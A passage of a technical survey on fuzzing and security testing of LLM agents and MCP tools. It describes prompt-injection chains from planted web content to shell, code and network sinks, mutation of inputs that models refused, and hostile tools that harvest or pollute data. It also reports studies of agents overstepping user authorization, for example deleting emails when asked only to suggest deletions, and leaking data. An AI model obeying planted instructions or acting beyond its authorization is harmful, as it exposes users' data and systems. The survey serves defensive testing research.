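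### Chains, prompts and reachability

ChainFuzzer produced working prompts for 2,213 of the 2,388 chains and reported 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications. Of these, 302 needed several tools and 63 needed only one.

Wu and colleagues checked 200 of the extracted chains by hand. Of the 740 links in these chains, 714 were real (96.5%), and 183 of the chains (91.5%) contained only real links. A sister project, *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of how many real links such an extraction misses. It links tools in a similar way, first checking data types and then using a language model to judge the links. Lin, Wu and colleagues also listed by hand all 720 real links in four test agents, and AgentRaft found 653 of them (90.7%). The misses probably weren't random, because AgentRaft tended to miss links that the tools' interfaces don't state explicitly.

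A real link lets data pass from one tool to the next, but an attacker's text may not get through intact, because the model between the tools may summarise or rewrite it. For *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026), three reviewers examined 353 input-sink pairs in programs that use language models. The attacker's content could get through the model to the sink in 110 of them (31%). ChainFuzzer tested different programs, but the figure suggests that a list of untested chains greatly overstates the number of working attacks.

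Prompt repair raised the share of runs in which the agents followed the intended chain from 27% to 95%, measured on the same 200 chains with ten runs each. The initial prompts already told the agents which tools to use, but the agents usually did something else.

The 95% is harder to relate to a real attack because it measures how well an agent follows a request that ChainFuzzer has tuned, sometimes over many rounds, to produce one particular sequence. A malicious user could tune a request the same way, but someone who has only planted a web page could not, since the request comes from an unsuspecting user. For planted content, ChainFuzzer shows that the attack works if a user happens to ask for the right steps, but how often users do so is unknown.

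### What the 365 vulnerabilities are

Wu and colleagues sort their findings by the type of sink and by who supplies the harmful input:

| Type of sink | Malicious user | Planted content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell command | 82 | 39 | 121 |
| Network request | 44 | 53 | 97 |
| Code execution | 53 | 26 | 79 |
| Database query | 29 | 16 | 45 |
| Template rendering | 17 | 6 | 23 |
| Total | 225 | 140 | 365 |

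In 225 cases, or 62%, the attacker is the user. How serious these are depends on where the agent runs. If strangers share an agent on a company's server, a user who can run commands there may be able to read other people's data. A user whose agent runs on their own laptop with their own permissions gains nothing, because they could already run the same commands in a terminal. Wu and colleagues have remote, cloud-hosted agents in mind, but their applications include OpenClaw, a personal assistant, and they don't count the two situations separately.

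The 140 cases with planted content are the ones relevant to the patch example and to indirect prompt injection generally. They outnumber the malicious-user cases only for network requests, probably because agents often take web addresses from the pages they read.

The command oracle can report a vulnerability when a tool has worked as intended. Some agents have a tool for running shell commands. When a user asks such an agent to run a command, the command function receives an argument that the user influenced, which the oracle counts as a vulnerability. Tools built to run code cause much the same problem, even though the oracle for code is stricter, because that oracle checks whether the test code runs. Commands and code account for 200 of the 365 findings. Wu and colleagues don't report how many of those 200 involve a tool built to run commands or code, so the number of unintended flaws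 could be much lower than 365.

Some of these findings are still useful. If text from a stranger's web page reaches a command tool, that is a real attack even though the tool worked as intended. The 82 command cases with a malicious user are the most doubtful.

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) defines vulnerabilities differently. The system tests servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. It doesn't count a tool as vulnerable if the tool's purpose is to run commands, and it requires an observable effect before counting a flaw as exploitable. It found 106 flaws in 39,884 repositories, so at most 0.3% of the repositories had one, whereas ChainFuzzer found flaws in 95% of its applications. Much of this gap must come from the size of the targets, since many MCP servers are small and ChainFuzzer's applications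 have 50 tools on average. VIPER-MCP also covers only three types of flaw. The difference in definitions must account for some of the gap as well.

ChainFuzzer reports 365 unique vulnerabilities but only 199 sink tools, so some tools must appear in the count more than once. Vulnerabilities counted as unique may therefore share a fix. For example, if three chains lead to the same unsafe database call, correcting that call may fix all three.

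Wu and colleagues didn't compare ChainFuzzer with AgentFuzz, though a comparison would help. The two studies share a sink list and 13 applications, which contained 31 of the 34 flaws AgentFuzz found. It is unclear whether ChainFuzzer's 63 single-tool cases include those 31 flaws, some of which developers may have fixed between the studies. Wu and colleagues also report no CVE identifiers or confirmations from developers. In this report's terms, many of their 365 cases are closer to findings than to verified attacks.

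### ChainFuzzer's ablations

Wu and colleagues removed three components one at a time. The system reported 63 vulnerabilities without chain extraction, 96 without prompt repair, and 132 without the mutation of blocked inputs.

The drop from 365 to 63, which they read as evidence that chain extraction matters most, follows from the definition. 63 is exactly the number of single-tool cases, and a system that builds no chains can't report a vulnerability that needs one. It would be more informative to know how many of the sinks in the other 302 cases an attacker could reach with a single call, since a malicious user in particular has little reason to go through four tools when one is enough.

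The result for prompt repair is better evidence. Without prompt repair, ChainFuzzer kept 26% of its findings, close to the 27% of runs in which the initial prompts produced the intended chain. This similarity would be expected if the main obstacle were that agents didn't follow the chain, and the repairs fixed that.

Mutation greatly increased the number of findings, but the system covered all five types of sink even without it. The size of the effect depends on the agent's model, which was GPT-5.1 in every application. Mutation would help less with a model that refuses less often.

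### Evidence from later systems

AgentFuzz's ablations leave some doubt about whether the feedback loop is worth having. VIPER-MCP provides a larger test. It first analyses the server's code to find a path from a tool's parameters to a sink and identify the tool it belongs to. It then evolves requests much as AgentFuzz does, using one mutator to get the agent to choose the right tool and another to adjust the argument. A language model gives each attempt two scores from 0 to 10, one for the choice of tool and one for how far the attacker's value got.

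Sun and colleagues ran this on 130 servers with known flaws, and the full system triggered a flaw on 120. It succeeded on 77 when it chose the next seed at random instead of by score, on 85 without the step that identifies the right tool, and on 86 with a single all-purpose mutator. Guided seed selection therefore made a much bigger difference here than in AgentFuzz, where random selection still found 26 of 34 flaws. One likely reason is that agents often corrected or cleaned up unusual arguments before passing them on, so the search needed several rounds of feedback to detect what the agent had changed.

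The score of 120 out of 130 overstates how complete the search is, because VIPER-MCP itself had found the flaws in 67 of these servers. If all ten failures were among the other 63, its success rate on flaws that other people found was 84%. Sun and colleagues attribute the failures to types of flaw that VIPER-MCP doesn't model, such as database injection.

The experiments also used different language models to write and score the attacks. GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 83 to 88 servers, depending on the model inside the agent, while Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on two at most because it refused to write the tests. Finding no vulnerabilities can therefore mean that the tester's own model refused to write the tests. Directed fuzzers for agents share this weakness with model-driven red teaming because they use a language model to mutate inputs.

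Cui (2026) questions the fixed sink list in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*. He searched 67 agent repositories and found 23,866 sensitive operations. His analysis could trace an input to the operation in only 41% of cases, and even then the operation may be safe. In his example, a search for a command call alone would treat three tools alike, although one passes on the agent's input, another overwrites the input with a constant, and the third accepts only commands on an approved list. Cui reproduced the behaviour of 22 operations in a small pilot set. One was a confirmed vulnerability, another was awaiting a decision, and existing protections made the other 20 safe. The set is too small to give a general rate, but it supports running an attack before counting it.

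Unlike Cui, who worries that sink lists flag too much, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentLens* that the lists cover too little, because testers often don't know in advance what kinds of flaw an agent has. AgentLens maps the agent's components, their weaknesses and its existing defences, then looks for paths from outside inputs to critical operations. It tests these paths in multi-turn conversations, which AgentFuzz can't do. On LangFlow, a tool for building agents, AgentLens found 11 flaws and AgentFuzz found 3. The comparison covers only one application, and AgentLens also draws on public reports of flaws in other agents, so its wider choice of targets may not explain the whole difference. Lv and colleagues also found 44 flaws in five coding agents and triggered each one in a running agent.

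### Harm without a sink

Suppose a user asks an agent to email a contract to a client, and a hidden instruction in a web page makes the agent send it to someone else. The email function works as designed, and it isn't on the sink list. The attack doesn't run a shell command or change the meaning of a database query.

ChainFuzzer might still detect the email tool if it sends messages through one of the listed network functions. But the oracle for network requests reacts only when the agent contacts an internal address, so it would miss the contract being emailed to a stranger, a payment to the wrong account, or a calendar entry that reveals a private meeting. VIPER-MCP has a similar gap, and Sun and colleagues state that it doesn't cover faulty logic or information disclosure.

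A tester can add the email function to the list of dangerous operations. AgentRaft treats any tool that shows data to a third party as a sink and any tool that retrieves the user's data as a source. It then searches for paths between them, much as ChainFuzzer does, and writes requests that should make the agent follow each path. Data can leak this way without an attacker. In one example, a user asks the agent to send an auditor the date and amount of a payment, and the agent sends the whole record, including the credit card number.

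Lin and colleagues tried this on five existing agents, including Claude Code and Codex, with the same model and tools in each. The agents followed the intended path in 2,337 of 2,370 tests. In 759 of those (32%), they sent data that the user hadn't asked them to share and the task didn't need. The share of requests that led to such a leak ranged from 12% for Claude Code to 34% for Codex. Since the model was the same, the software around it must make a large difference.

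Backward search therefore also works for this kind of harm. In one of AgentRaft's test agents, it reached 75 of 76 known leaking paths with 150 requests, while requests written without the tool graph reached fewer than a fifth of them with 300. The comparison favours AgentRaft because it had found those 76 paths itself, but the gap is wide.

The oracle is harder to carry over. A sink such as a shell command is so dangerous that an attacker's text reaching it is a reasonable sign of trouble. But every email tool sends data to other people, so data reaching the tool is not a sign of trouble by itself, and the oracle has to take into account what the user wanted. AgentRaft gets this information by writing the requests itself and specifying beforehand which fields the user means to share. A panel of three language models then judges whether the task needed any of the other fields that the agent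 sent.

Even this definition doesn't cover the misdirected contract. AgentRaft counts data as over-exposed if the agent sent it, the user didn't intend to send it and the task didn't require it. The user did intend to send the contract, so AgentRaft would report no problem. Its rule doesn't check whether the data went to the intended recipient.

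## Experiments with sanitizers and other automatic checks on tools

A fuzzer that only detects crashes will miss a file tool that reads outside its workspace folder and reports success. A list of dangerous functions wouldn't help much either, because the tool is supposed to open files. The tester needs to know which files the tool may open.

Ananto and colleagues get this kind of information from the descriptions that tools already provide to agents. Two arguments may both be strings, but a path within a workspace and a web address need different test inputs and checks. Their system, ToFu, published in October 2026, uses the descriptions to decide which checks to run.

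### How ToFu turns a description into a test

ToFu has a library of 74 sanitizers, most of them based on the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software flaws. Each sanitizer specifies which arguments it applies to, which hostile inputs to try, what must not happen, and what to record to check that it didn't. For example, the file tool's sanitizer applies to arguments that look like paths. It tries paths that lead out of the permitted folder, records which files the tool opens, and checks that they are all inside that folder.

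A language model selects an average of three sanitizers per tool from the library, based on the tool's name, description and argument schema. This selection affects only 27 of the library's 74 sanitizers. Another 46 run on every call or whenever the relevant evidence appears, and ToFu never runs the remaining one. The model then writes about 11 seeds per tool by fitting ready-made hostile values to the tool's arguments.

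Atheris, a coverage-guided fuzzer for Python, then mutates the seeds for 60 seconds per tool. ToFu keeps the mutated calls in the format the tool accepts, since the tool would otherwise reject most of them before running any interesting code. Meanwhile, 21 tracers record what the tool does by intercepting Python functions, such as those that open files, start processes or connect to the network. For the file tool, the sanitizer takes the recorded path, resolves any links and shortcuts in it, and checks whether the result is still inside the workspace.

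The fuzzing itself does not involve the model. ToFu makes about 43 calls per second, which would be impossible if a model had to evaluate each one. A fixed check also returns the same result whenever the recorded events are the same.

It is this fast because it calls the tools directly, without an agent. Its results therefore show what a tool does with a hostile argument, but not whether an attacker could get an agent to send one. Ananto and colleagues treat every argument as hostile because an agent may have copied it from a web page or another tool's output.

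### Tools whose code is hidden

The tracers work only inside Python programs. For JavaScript tools, and any others that ToFu can reach only from outside, it instead checks whether the tool accepts an input it should refuse, which is a weaker test. The model writes a rule for each of these checks when it selects the sanitizers. The rule may require the tool to raise an error, allow it to return a harmless value such as an empty list, or allow any result because the tool is meant for such inputs.

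According to its description, one JavaScript tool took screenshots of web pages. When ToFu gave it the address of a file on the server's disk, it returned a picture of the file. ToFu couldn't observe the file being opened, but the successful reply broke the rule, and Ananto and colleagues later confirmed the flaw by hand.

A successful reply doesn't always mean that something bad happened, because the tool might have ignored the hostile part of the input. Of ToFu's 508 initial reports, 182 were based only on the tool accepting a bad input. In the other 326, ToFu had recorded the dangerous operation itself or found the hostile text unaltered in the output. The model also influences these verdicts, because its reading of the description determines which rule applies, but it isn't used to evaluate results.

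### What ToFu found

Ananto and colleagues ran ToFu on 273 open-source MCP servers with 3,405 tools. They checked all 508 reports by hand and rejected 103 (20%) because the tool wasn't vulnerable. Another 152 were duplicates. That left 253 bugs, which affected 343 tools on 118 servers.

The 118 servers are 43% of the 273, but the way the researchers chose the 273 probably inflates this figure. A server qualified only if at least one of its tools returned successfully on a hostile input, so a server that refused every hostile input would be excluded. ToFu ran at least one call on 417 servers, and 118 is 28% of those. The affected tools are 10% of the 3,405, but ToFu executed only about 1,500 tools in each full run, so the share among the tools it tested is probably closer to a quarter.

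Two fairly mild types make up 68% of the bugs. In 115 cases, a tool returned part of its input without neutralising the markup in it, which matters mainly if a browser displays the result. In 58, a caller could forge log entries by inserting line breaks. The more serious bugs include 64 cases in which a tool or group of tools opened files outside its folder, 7 bugs that let a caller reach internal network addresses, 5 that sent out sensitive data, and 3 that let a caller run commands.

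*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset of 24 publicly disclosed flaws, has a very different mix from ToFu's findings. Most of its entries are of high or critical severity, and command injection, path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) and remote code execution account for most of them. The difference is presumably partly because people are more likely to report serious flaws, whereas ToFu reports anything its sanitizers recognise.

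Four servers also damaged or interfered with the test machine. One deleted files outside its workspace, another ended terminal sessions it hadn't started, and a third launched processes without limit. This risk alone makes it necessary to isolate tools while fuzzing them.

### Comparison with other scanners

Ananto and colleagues ran five other systems on the same 273 servers:

| System | Method | Servers flagged | Overlap with ToFu |
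|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | A model reviews each tool | 119 | 71 |
| ToFu | Fuzzing with sanitizers | 118 | – |
| CodeQL | Code analysis | 95 | 56 |
| ToolFuzz | An agent tries generated requests | 92 | 56 |
| VIPER-MCP, first stage | Code analysis | 48 | 36 |
| VIPER-MCP, second stage | An agent attempts the attack | 11 | 7 |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | Descriptions and code analysis | 46 | 23 |

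These counts can't be used to rank the systems. ToFu's 118 is what remained after the manual check, while the others count each system's own reports, which cover different kinds of problem. ToolFuzz, for instance, looks for tools that an agent can't use correctly by following their documentation.

Together, the other systems flagged 110 of the 118 servers that ToFu flagged, though not necessarily for the same flaws. Since ToFu added only eight servers, its main contribution is evidence that a tool misbehaves when it runs.

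The other systems flagged 88 servers that ToFu did not. About 63% of these servers failed to start, hung, or rejected every input before their main code ran. One server had 123 tools, but only one returned successfully because the rest needed a login. A runtime check can't find a flaw in code it never reaches, but code analysis can examine that code without a working account.

### What the model and the fuzzer contribute

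Three full runs of ToFu with the same model output produced 436, 428 and 427 reports, but only 342 reports appeared in all three. A single 60-second run therefore misses a good deal of what the system could find.

Ananto and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time. They didn't check these results by hand, so some of the reports will be false. The number of reports fell by 8% without the model's seeds, by 28% without its choice of sanitizers, and by 32% without either. These percentages make the model look less important than it is, because almost all the remaining reports were of the two mild types. Reports of path traversal fell from about 100 to zero once the model no longer chose the sanitizers.

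Switching on every sanitizer exposed 13 real bugs that the normal version had missed. Five were in one JavaScript server, for which the model had chosen a check that works only in Python. But it also more than doubled the number of reports, and among tools flagged only with every sanitizer on, over 90% of the reports were false.

Starting with an empty corpus instead of seeds caused the biggest loss, 43%. Only one report of path traversal remained, even though the model still chose the sanitizers. The fuzzer's mutations almost never produced a path that led out of a folder, so nearly all the path traversal findings depended on someone supplying a hostile path in the seeds.

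It is unclear how much coverage feedback helped, because no version ran without it. Most tools approached their final coverage within a minute. Ananto and colleagues tested 34 servers for much longer and found 22 of the 253 bugs in those runs, the last after 70 minutes.

### One call at a time

ToFu tests single calls. It acknowledges that some bugs require a sequence of calls, for example when one call creates a resource and another changes or deletes it. It leaves testing sequences to future work and describes choosing useful ones across a large collection of tools as an open problem.

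The existing sanitizers could run unchanged at each call in a sequence. This would catch a chain in which some call breaks its own tool's rules, but many exploit chains contain no such call. For example, ToFu's check for stolen data reports a tool that reads a sensitive file and sends the contents out during the same call. If an agent reads the file with one tool and emails it with another, neither call does both, and both tools may have done exactly what their descriptions promise.

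### Chord and cross-tool contamination

Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Les Dissonances*, studied harm that passes between tools. They assume that one of the agent's tools comes from an attacker. This is plausible because developers often import tools in bundles, and volunteers write many of them with little security review. But it is a stronger assumption than that an attacker can plant text in a web page, since the attacker has to get a tool installed.

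The hostile tool is designed to get the agent to call it just before or after a legitimate one. It can then harvest data that the agent got from the user or another tool, or pollute the data going into or coming out of the legitimate tool. In one run, an agent that was supposed to look up Netflix's share price looked up Nike's instead.

Li and colleagues built Chord to test real tools for this automatically. For each target, GPT-4o writes two hostile test tools, one to run before the target and one to run after it. Chord gives an agent five tasks that need the target and restarts the agent from a clean state each time. If the agent calls the hostile tool in fewer than three of the five rounds, Chord revises the tool and tries again. It then runs separate five-round tests for harvesting and for pollution.

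Li and colleagues collected 281 tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular frameworks for building agents, and could run 66 of them. They left out tools that needed a paid account or a complicated set-up. The agent called the hostile tool alongside 50 of the 66 targets (76%). Harvesting worked with 48 (73%) and pollution with 45 (68%). The researchers checked the results by hand and found no false positives.

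A target counted if the attack succeeded even once in either position. This criterion is easy to meet, since an attack that works 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten rounds. Most targets far exceeded it when the hostile tool ran first, with a median success rate of 100% for getting the agent to call the hostile tool. Pollution was less reliable, and only half of the affected targets had two or more successes in five rounds.

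Calling these 50 tools vulnerable is a little misleading, because they may contain no flaw. The share-price tool correctly returned the requested price. The agent made the mistake of trusting the tool next to it, and changing the share-price tool's code would not necessarily prevent that. The results therefore reflect the agent's model as much as the tools. With the hostile tool first, the agent called it in 75% of rounds with GPT-4o, 58% with GPT-OSS 120B and 26% with Llama 4 Scout. Llama 4 Scout often got the order of the calls wrong or produced invalid ones, so its lower figure is not evidence of caution. All three models are old by late-2026 standards.

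Li and colleagues also tried four existing defences on ten of the targets. When the hostile tool came first, harvesting succeeded in 49% of attempts without a defence and in 50% to 59% with one. These defences mostly look for content that doesn't fit the task, and the hostile tools are written to fit it.

Unlike ToFu, Chord runs real sequences of tools. But it always pairs its own hostile tool with a target the tester has chosen, so it tests one pattern many times instead of searching for new ones. This also makes its oracle easier to build, because the stolen data arrives in a tool the tester controls.

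### Observed effects

The most direct oracle checks what a tool did to the system around it. ToFu's tracers and ChainFuzzer's stricter sink checks both work this way. VIPER-MCP adds a language model to this kind of check. It hooks the dangerous functions its code analysis identified and records whether the attacker's value reaches them. The model then reads this evidence and grades the attempt on a scale from no progress to a completed attack. An attempt that only reaches the function counts as a success during the search, but not as one of the 106 flaws that Sun and colleagues reported. So far, 67 of those flaws have CVE identifiers.

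VIPER-MCP raised no false alarms on 130 servers that two security experts had judged free of such flaws, compared with 32 for Cisco's scanner and 56 for MCPSafetyScanner. With a sample of this size, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2%.

Ananto and colleagues got less accurate results when they ran VIPER-MCP themselves. Four of its 11 confirmed attacks were on tools whose purpose is to run code or commands. Sun and colleagues explicitly exclude such tools, but the model that graded the evidence accepted the attacks. On another server, the code analysis found a real flaw, but the agent tested it with a harmless public web address, so VIPER-MCP confirmed nothing. ToFu found that flaw because it passes hostile values straight to the tool.

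A more general problem, which better hooks can't fix, is that the same effect can be harmful or harmless. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) pairs every attack in AgentDojo and WASP, two standard collections of tests for agents, with an ordinary request for the same action. An attacker might want an agent to change the user's password, but so might a user whose password has leaked. Sending someone's passport and bank details to an outside address could be theft or part of a visa application.

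Checking the arguments more carefully isn't enough. *AIRGuard* (2026) points out that an email address can be valid, and even appear in a document the agent was meant to read, without being one the user wanted to write to. This is the problem with the contract that goes to the wrong person.

### Fixed rules and model judges

A second kind of oracle applies fixed rules to the trace. A rule might forbid a refund unless the agent has checked that the customer is eligible. A third kind uses a language model to check the trace for anything that went wrong.

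Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, compared the two on a simulated customer-support desk with seven tools and a written procedure. He used 100 correct runs and 300 runs with a single inserted fault, 50 of each type, so he knew the right answer for every run. The table gives the share of faults that each oracle detected:

| Fault | Eight fixed rules | Model told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
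| Wrong tool | 0% | 100% |
| Invented argument | 100% | 100% |
| Skipped eligibility check | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong refund amount | 100% | 100% |
| Stopped too early | 100% | 96% |
| Invented promise to the customer | 0% | 18% |

Neither raised a false alarm on the 100 correct runs. The rules missed every fault of two types because nobody had written a rule for them. Mohammadi later added a rule that required tools to be called in an exact order, and it caught all 50 wrong-tool faults without flagging any of the correct runs. But those correct runs all followed the same script. The new rule flagged 27 of 47 real-agent runs that the original rules had passed, presumably because a real agent can vary its steps without doing anything wrong.

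The model's success depended heavily on what it read and what Mohammadi asked it to do. When it was given only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, it flagged 33% of the correct runs. It also flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in each of the four types that leave the reply unchanged, but it flagged the correct versions of those runs just as often, so it had not detected the faults. A smaller model that received every step flagged all 100 correct runs.

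*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu et al., 2026) found a larger gap between rules and judges in runs by real agents. Its test suite has 125 rules about forbidden actions across 86 tasks. In more than 2,000 traces from five models, the rules detected 27 safety violations. A model judge missed 12 of them, although it had the full transcript, including every tool call, and the source code of the rules. With the server logs added, it missed the same 12 and raised two more false alarms. The judge sometimes excused an action that a rule would have flagged by matching the forbidden argument.

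This comparison favours the rules, because the 27 violations include only those that matched a rule. The success of Mohammadi's judge on similar faults is also harder to explain. Some of the difference is probably because his runs were short and his judge was explicitly told to check each step. When he showed the judge every step but asked only about the reply, it became noticeably worse at separating faulty runs from correct ones.

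Error rates that might be tolerable in a small evaluation are a serious problem in a search. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that model judges misclassified between 9% and 24% of runs by agents that operate phones. At 9%, a campaign of 7,000 runs would contain about 630 wrong verdicts. Using the judge's score to choose the next attempts can increase the number of errors, because the search will keep trying variations of whatever the judge wrongly flags.

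Many evaluations now combine fixed checks with a model judge. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), for example, uses fixed checks when the arguments, results or changes to the system are enough to decide, and a model judge when someone has to interpret the request or the meaning of an action. It counts only actions that the agent carried out. If the judge can't decide and nothing else shows a violation, the run doesn't count towards the final rate.

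### Acting against the user's wishes

Suppose a user asks an agent to suggest which emails to delete, and the agent deletes them. The emails were all advertisements, so the user lost nothing of value, and the email tool worked correctly, but the agent did more than the user authorized. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* to argue that most safety tests miss this type of failure because they look for harmful consequences.

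One study built 286 tasks from 44 real cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions. Each task specifies the user's request, what counts as completing it, and which actions would go beyond it. Agents took such actions in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. In matched tasks, the rate was 17.9% when the forbidden action would cause direct harm and 20.8% when it would not, so an oracle that checks only for harm would miss many of these cases. Agents also overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions (17.6%).

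The oracle in this study relies on someone having decided in advance what each user had not authorized. ToFu can take its rules from a tool's description, but a tester could not learn from an email tool's description whether a particular user wanted particular messages deleted. A fuzzer that generates thousands of new requests would need a new authorization boundary for each one, and a list of forbidden actions covers only the mistakes its author thought of.

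Testers also have to record everything the agent does. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) logged the commands that coding agents sent to the operating system and the calls they made to their built-in tools, because an agent can edit a file without running a command. Each of their 500 scenarios has a harmless request and a set of traps, such as an old file that holds the only copy of some passwords. Fixed rules record when the agent sets off a trap. The researchers relabelled a sample of 50 runs and found that the rules had missed no violations.

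In their paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the request stated what the agent had permission to do. When the researchers removed that statement and changed nothing else, it overstepped in 17.1% of the scenarios. A tester who spells out the user's wishes to make the verdict clear may therefore prevent the behaviour the test is meant to detect.

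## Experiments on coverage and exploration

An oracle judges a run after it finishes, but a fuzzer also needs a measure of coverage to decide what to try next. For an agent, coverage could be a count of the lines of code, tools, sequences of tools, environment states or kinds of outcome reached so far. All of these counts can rise steadily in a campaign that never comes close to finding an exploit chain.

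### Lines of code

*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how much code the developers' own tests run in ten popular open-source agents. On average, 22% of an agent's lines and 32% of its branches are in code that depends on the model's output, such as the code that reads a tool call and decides whether to allow it. The tests ran 44% of those lines.

Line coverage is good at showing what nobody has tested. In a sample of 700 conditions from this code, the tests covered every outcome for half of the policy checks but only 18% of the error-recovery conditions.

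Coverage is worse at showing whether a test would detect a fault than at showing which code the test ran. Xiong and colleagues made small deliberate changes to the code and checked whether any test failed. The tests caught 34% of these faults, never ran 38%, and ran another 26% without failing, so they missed more than four in ten of the faults they ran. Even the tests for Kimi Code, the best-tested agent, caught only 71% of the faults while running 93% of the relevant lines.

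Targeting untested lines does find bugs, though. Xiong and colleagues built a test generator that works this way, and it detected 43 of 250 historical bugs, while the best existing generator detected 2. It also found 122 bugs in current versions, 69 of which developers have confirmed.

These are coding mistakes, and an exploit chain may not need one. In the patch example, the search, download, save and run tools all work as intended. Four harmless runs, one for each tool, could cover every line of code the attack uses.

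### Tools and sequences of tools

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, defines tool coverage as the share of an agent's tools that the tests have called at least once. If the tests call 3 of 10 tools, coverage is 30%, and the tester knows which 7 to try next. Because a single trivial call counts as much as a hundred varied ones, Bhardwaj adds a separate measure for extreme arguments, such as empty lists and very long strings.

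An ordered pair of tool calls is closer to an exploit chain than a single call is. *VISTA* (2026), a toolkit that tests agents with simulated users, records each pair of consecutive calls in a grid with one row and one column per tool. It then calculates how varied the agent's next call is, given the current one. The grid would show, for example, if the agent had never called the run tool straight after the save tool.

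But a campaign can cover every pair in a chain without producing the chain. The agent might search and download in one run, download and save in another, and save and run in a third. A pair also doesn't show what passed between the calls. An agent that saves a shopping list and then runs the user's own script covers the same pair as one that saves and runs an attacker's file. VISTA partly addresses this with another measure that compares the arguments as well as the tool names.

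Whole paths would separate some of these cases, but there are too many paths to list. Bhardwaj divides the number of paths seen by an estimate of the total from the Chao1 formula. Coverage measured this way can fall even when a tester finds a new path. Suppose a tester has seen 24 paths, 6 of them once and 3 of them twice. The estimated total is 30, so coverage is 80%. If the next run follows a new path, the estimated total rises to about 33 and coverage falls to 75%.

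### States of the environment

A state measure records what the calls have changed. *Planarian* (2026), a system for managing agents' state, counts files, running processes and the state of outside network services as part of the environment. *SABER* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, shows why this is useful with an example in which an agent can choose between two plausible tools. One moves some files and updates a log, while the other deletes a shared cache, so the difference is obvious from the files afterwards.

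The trouble is that the number of states has no natural limit. Bhardwaj's formula for state coverage is

1 − e^(−n/λ)

where n is the number of distinct states seen, after some simplification, and λ is the number the tester expects for that type of agent. If λ is 100, then 100 states give a coverage of 63%. If λ is 1,000, the same 100 states give 10%. And an agent that saves its notes under a new file name in every run may add a state each time without doing anything of interest.

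In *When Fuzzing Becomes Agentic*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared state coverage with code coverage. They are concerned with the software that agents act through, which may fail only after a long series of valid steps, but they tested only a conventional chess program from a DARPA hacking contest. With the right series of moves, a player can move a knight off the edge of the board and corrupt the program's memory.

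ASA-Fuzz uses language models to prepare the fuzzer. The models read the source code, identify the variables that define the program's state and add code that prints them. For the chess program, the state was the whole board, written as a string of 64 characters. Another model writes mutators that follow the rules of the game, including one that makes legal knight moves. The fuzzer keeps any input that produces a new board state.

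After two hours, ASA-Fuzz had found more than 100,000 different boards, 929 times as many as AFL++. The typical ASA-Fuzz input made 25 moves that changed the board, compared with about 3 for AFL++. Yet AFL++ had slightly higher code coverage, at about 470 edges (jumps between blocks of code) to ASA-Fuzz's 450. Yin and colleagues think AFL++ was mostly exploring the code that rejects bad input. Judged by code coverage alone, the two would have seemed to be doing about equally well.

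The 929-fold gap exaggerates ASA-Fuzz's advantage, because ASA-Fuzz is designed to increase the number of boards. AFL++ saves an input only if it reaches new code. Yin and colleagues measured only saved inputs, so they would not have counted a new board that AFL++ reached through code it had already reached.

It is also unclear how much 100,000 boards help. In this version of chess, pieces swap places instead of capturing each other, so a fuzzer can keep finding new boards almost forever by shuffling pieces far from the knight. Yin and colleagues assume that more boards mean a better chance of triggering the flaw, but they don't report whether any of the fuzzers triggered it.

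### Kinds of outcome

A tester could also count the kinds of harm that a set of tests has exposed. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to look for gaps in safety benchmarks. A language model turns each benchmark case into a rule that would have prevented the harm. The researchers reduce these rules to a short list, generate new test cases, and add the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time. They drop each new case once the agent handles it safely, and count any it still handles unsafely after the last rule as one the benchmark didn't cover.

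With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, between 13% and 78% of the generated cases remained unsafe, depending on the environment. With GPT-5, the range was 7% to 13% across five environments.

This measure is much closer to harm than the others, but it depends on the model and the judge as well as the benchmark. In the email environment, the share of uncovered cases on the same benchmark was 56% for GPT-4o-mini and 10% for GPT-5. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-5 being safer to begin with and better at applying the rules to unfamiliar cases. When GPT-4.1 judged the runs, the share for GPT-4o-mini fell from 56% to 46%.

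Chen and colleagues separately count how many of the remaining cases are new. A case can count as new because of its scenario, even if the agent makes a familiar mistake at a familiar step. Their generator is designed to vary the user's job and business, so some of the growth in this count may come from the same mistake in different settings. Most of the cases involve no attacker, so they are unsafe outcomes but not exploit chains.

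### Coverage and the number of failures

*FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) fuzzed 16 small multi-agent applications. The system reads the source code and lists the behaviours each agent could show. A language model then matches the log of each run against the list. FLARE covered 91.4% of the behaviours, compared with 90.1% for LLM-Fuzzer, an older tool that varies the user's request.

Despite this near tie, FLARE reported 61 failures and LLM-Fuzzer reported 6. The difference comes from the oracle, because LLM-Fuzzer could detect only crashes. Only 5 of FLARE's failures were crashes. The other 56 were functional, such as an agent that analysed property listings in Milan when its instructions specified Rome. LLM-Fuzzer may well have caused similar failures without detecting them.

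Coverage and the number of failures found can move in opposite directions. When Hui and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro inside FLARE, behaviour coverage fell to 81.6%, but the number of functional failures found rose from 56 to 67. They think the newer model was better at detecting subtle departures from the specification.

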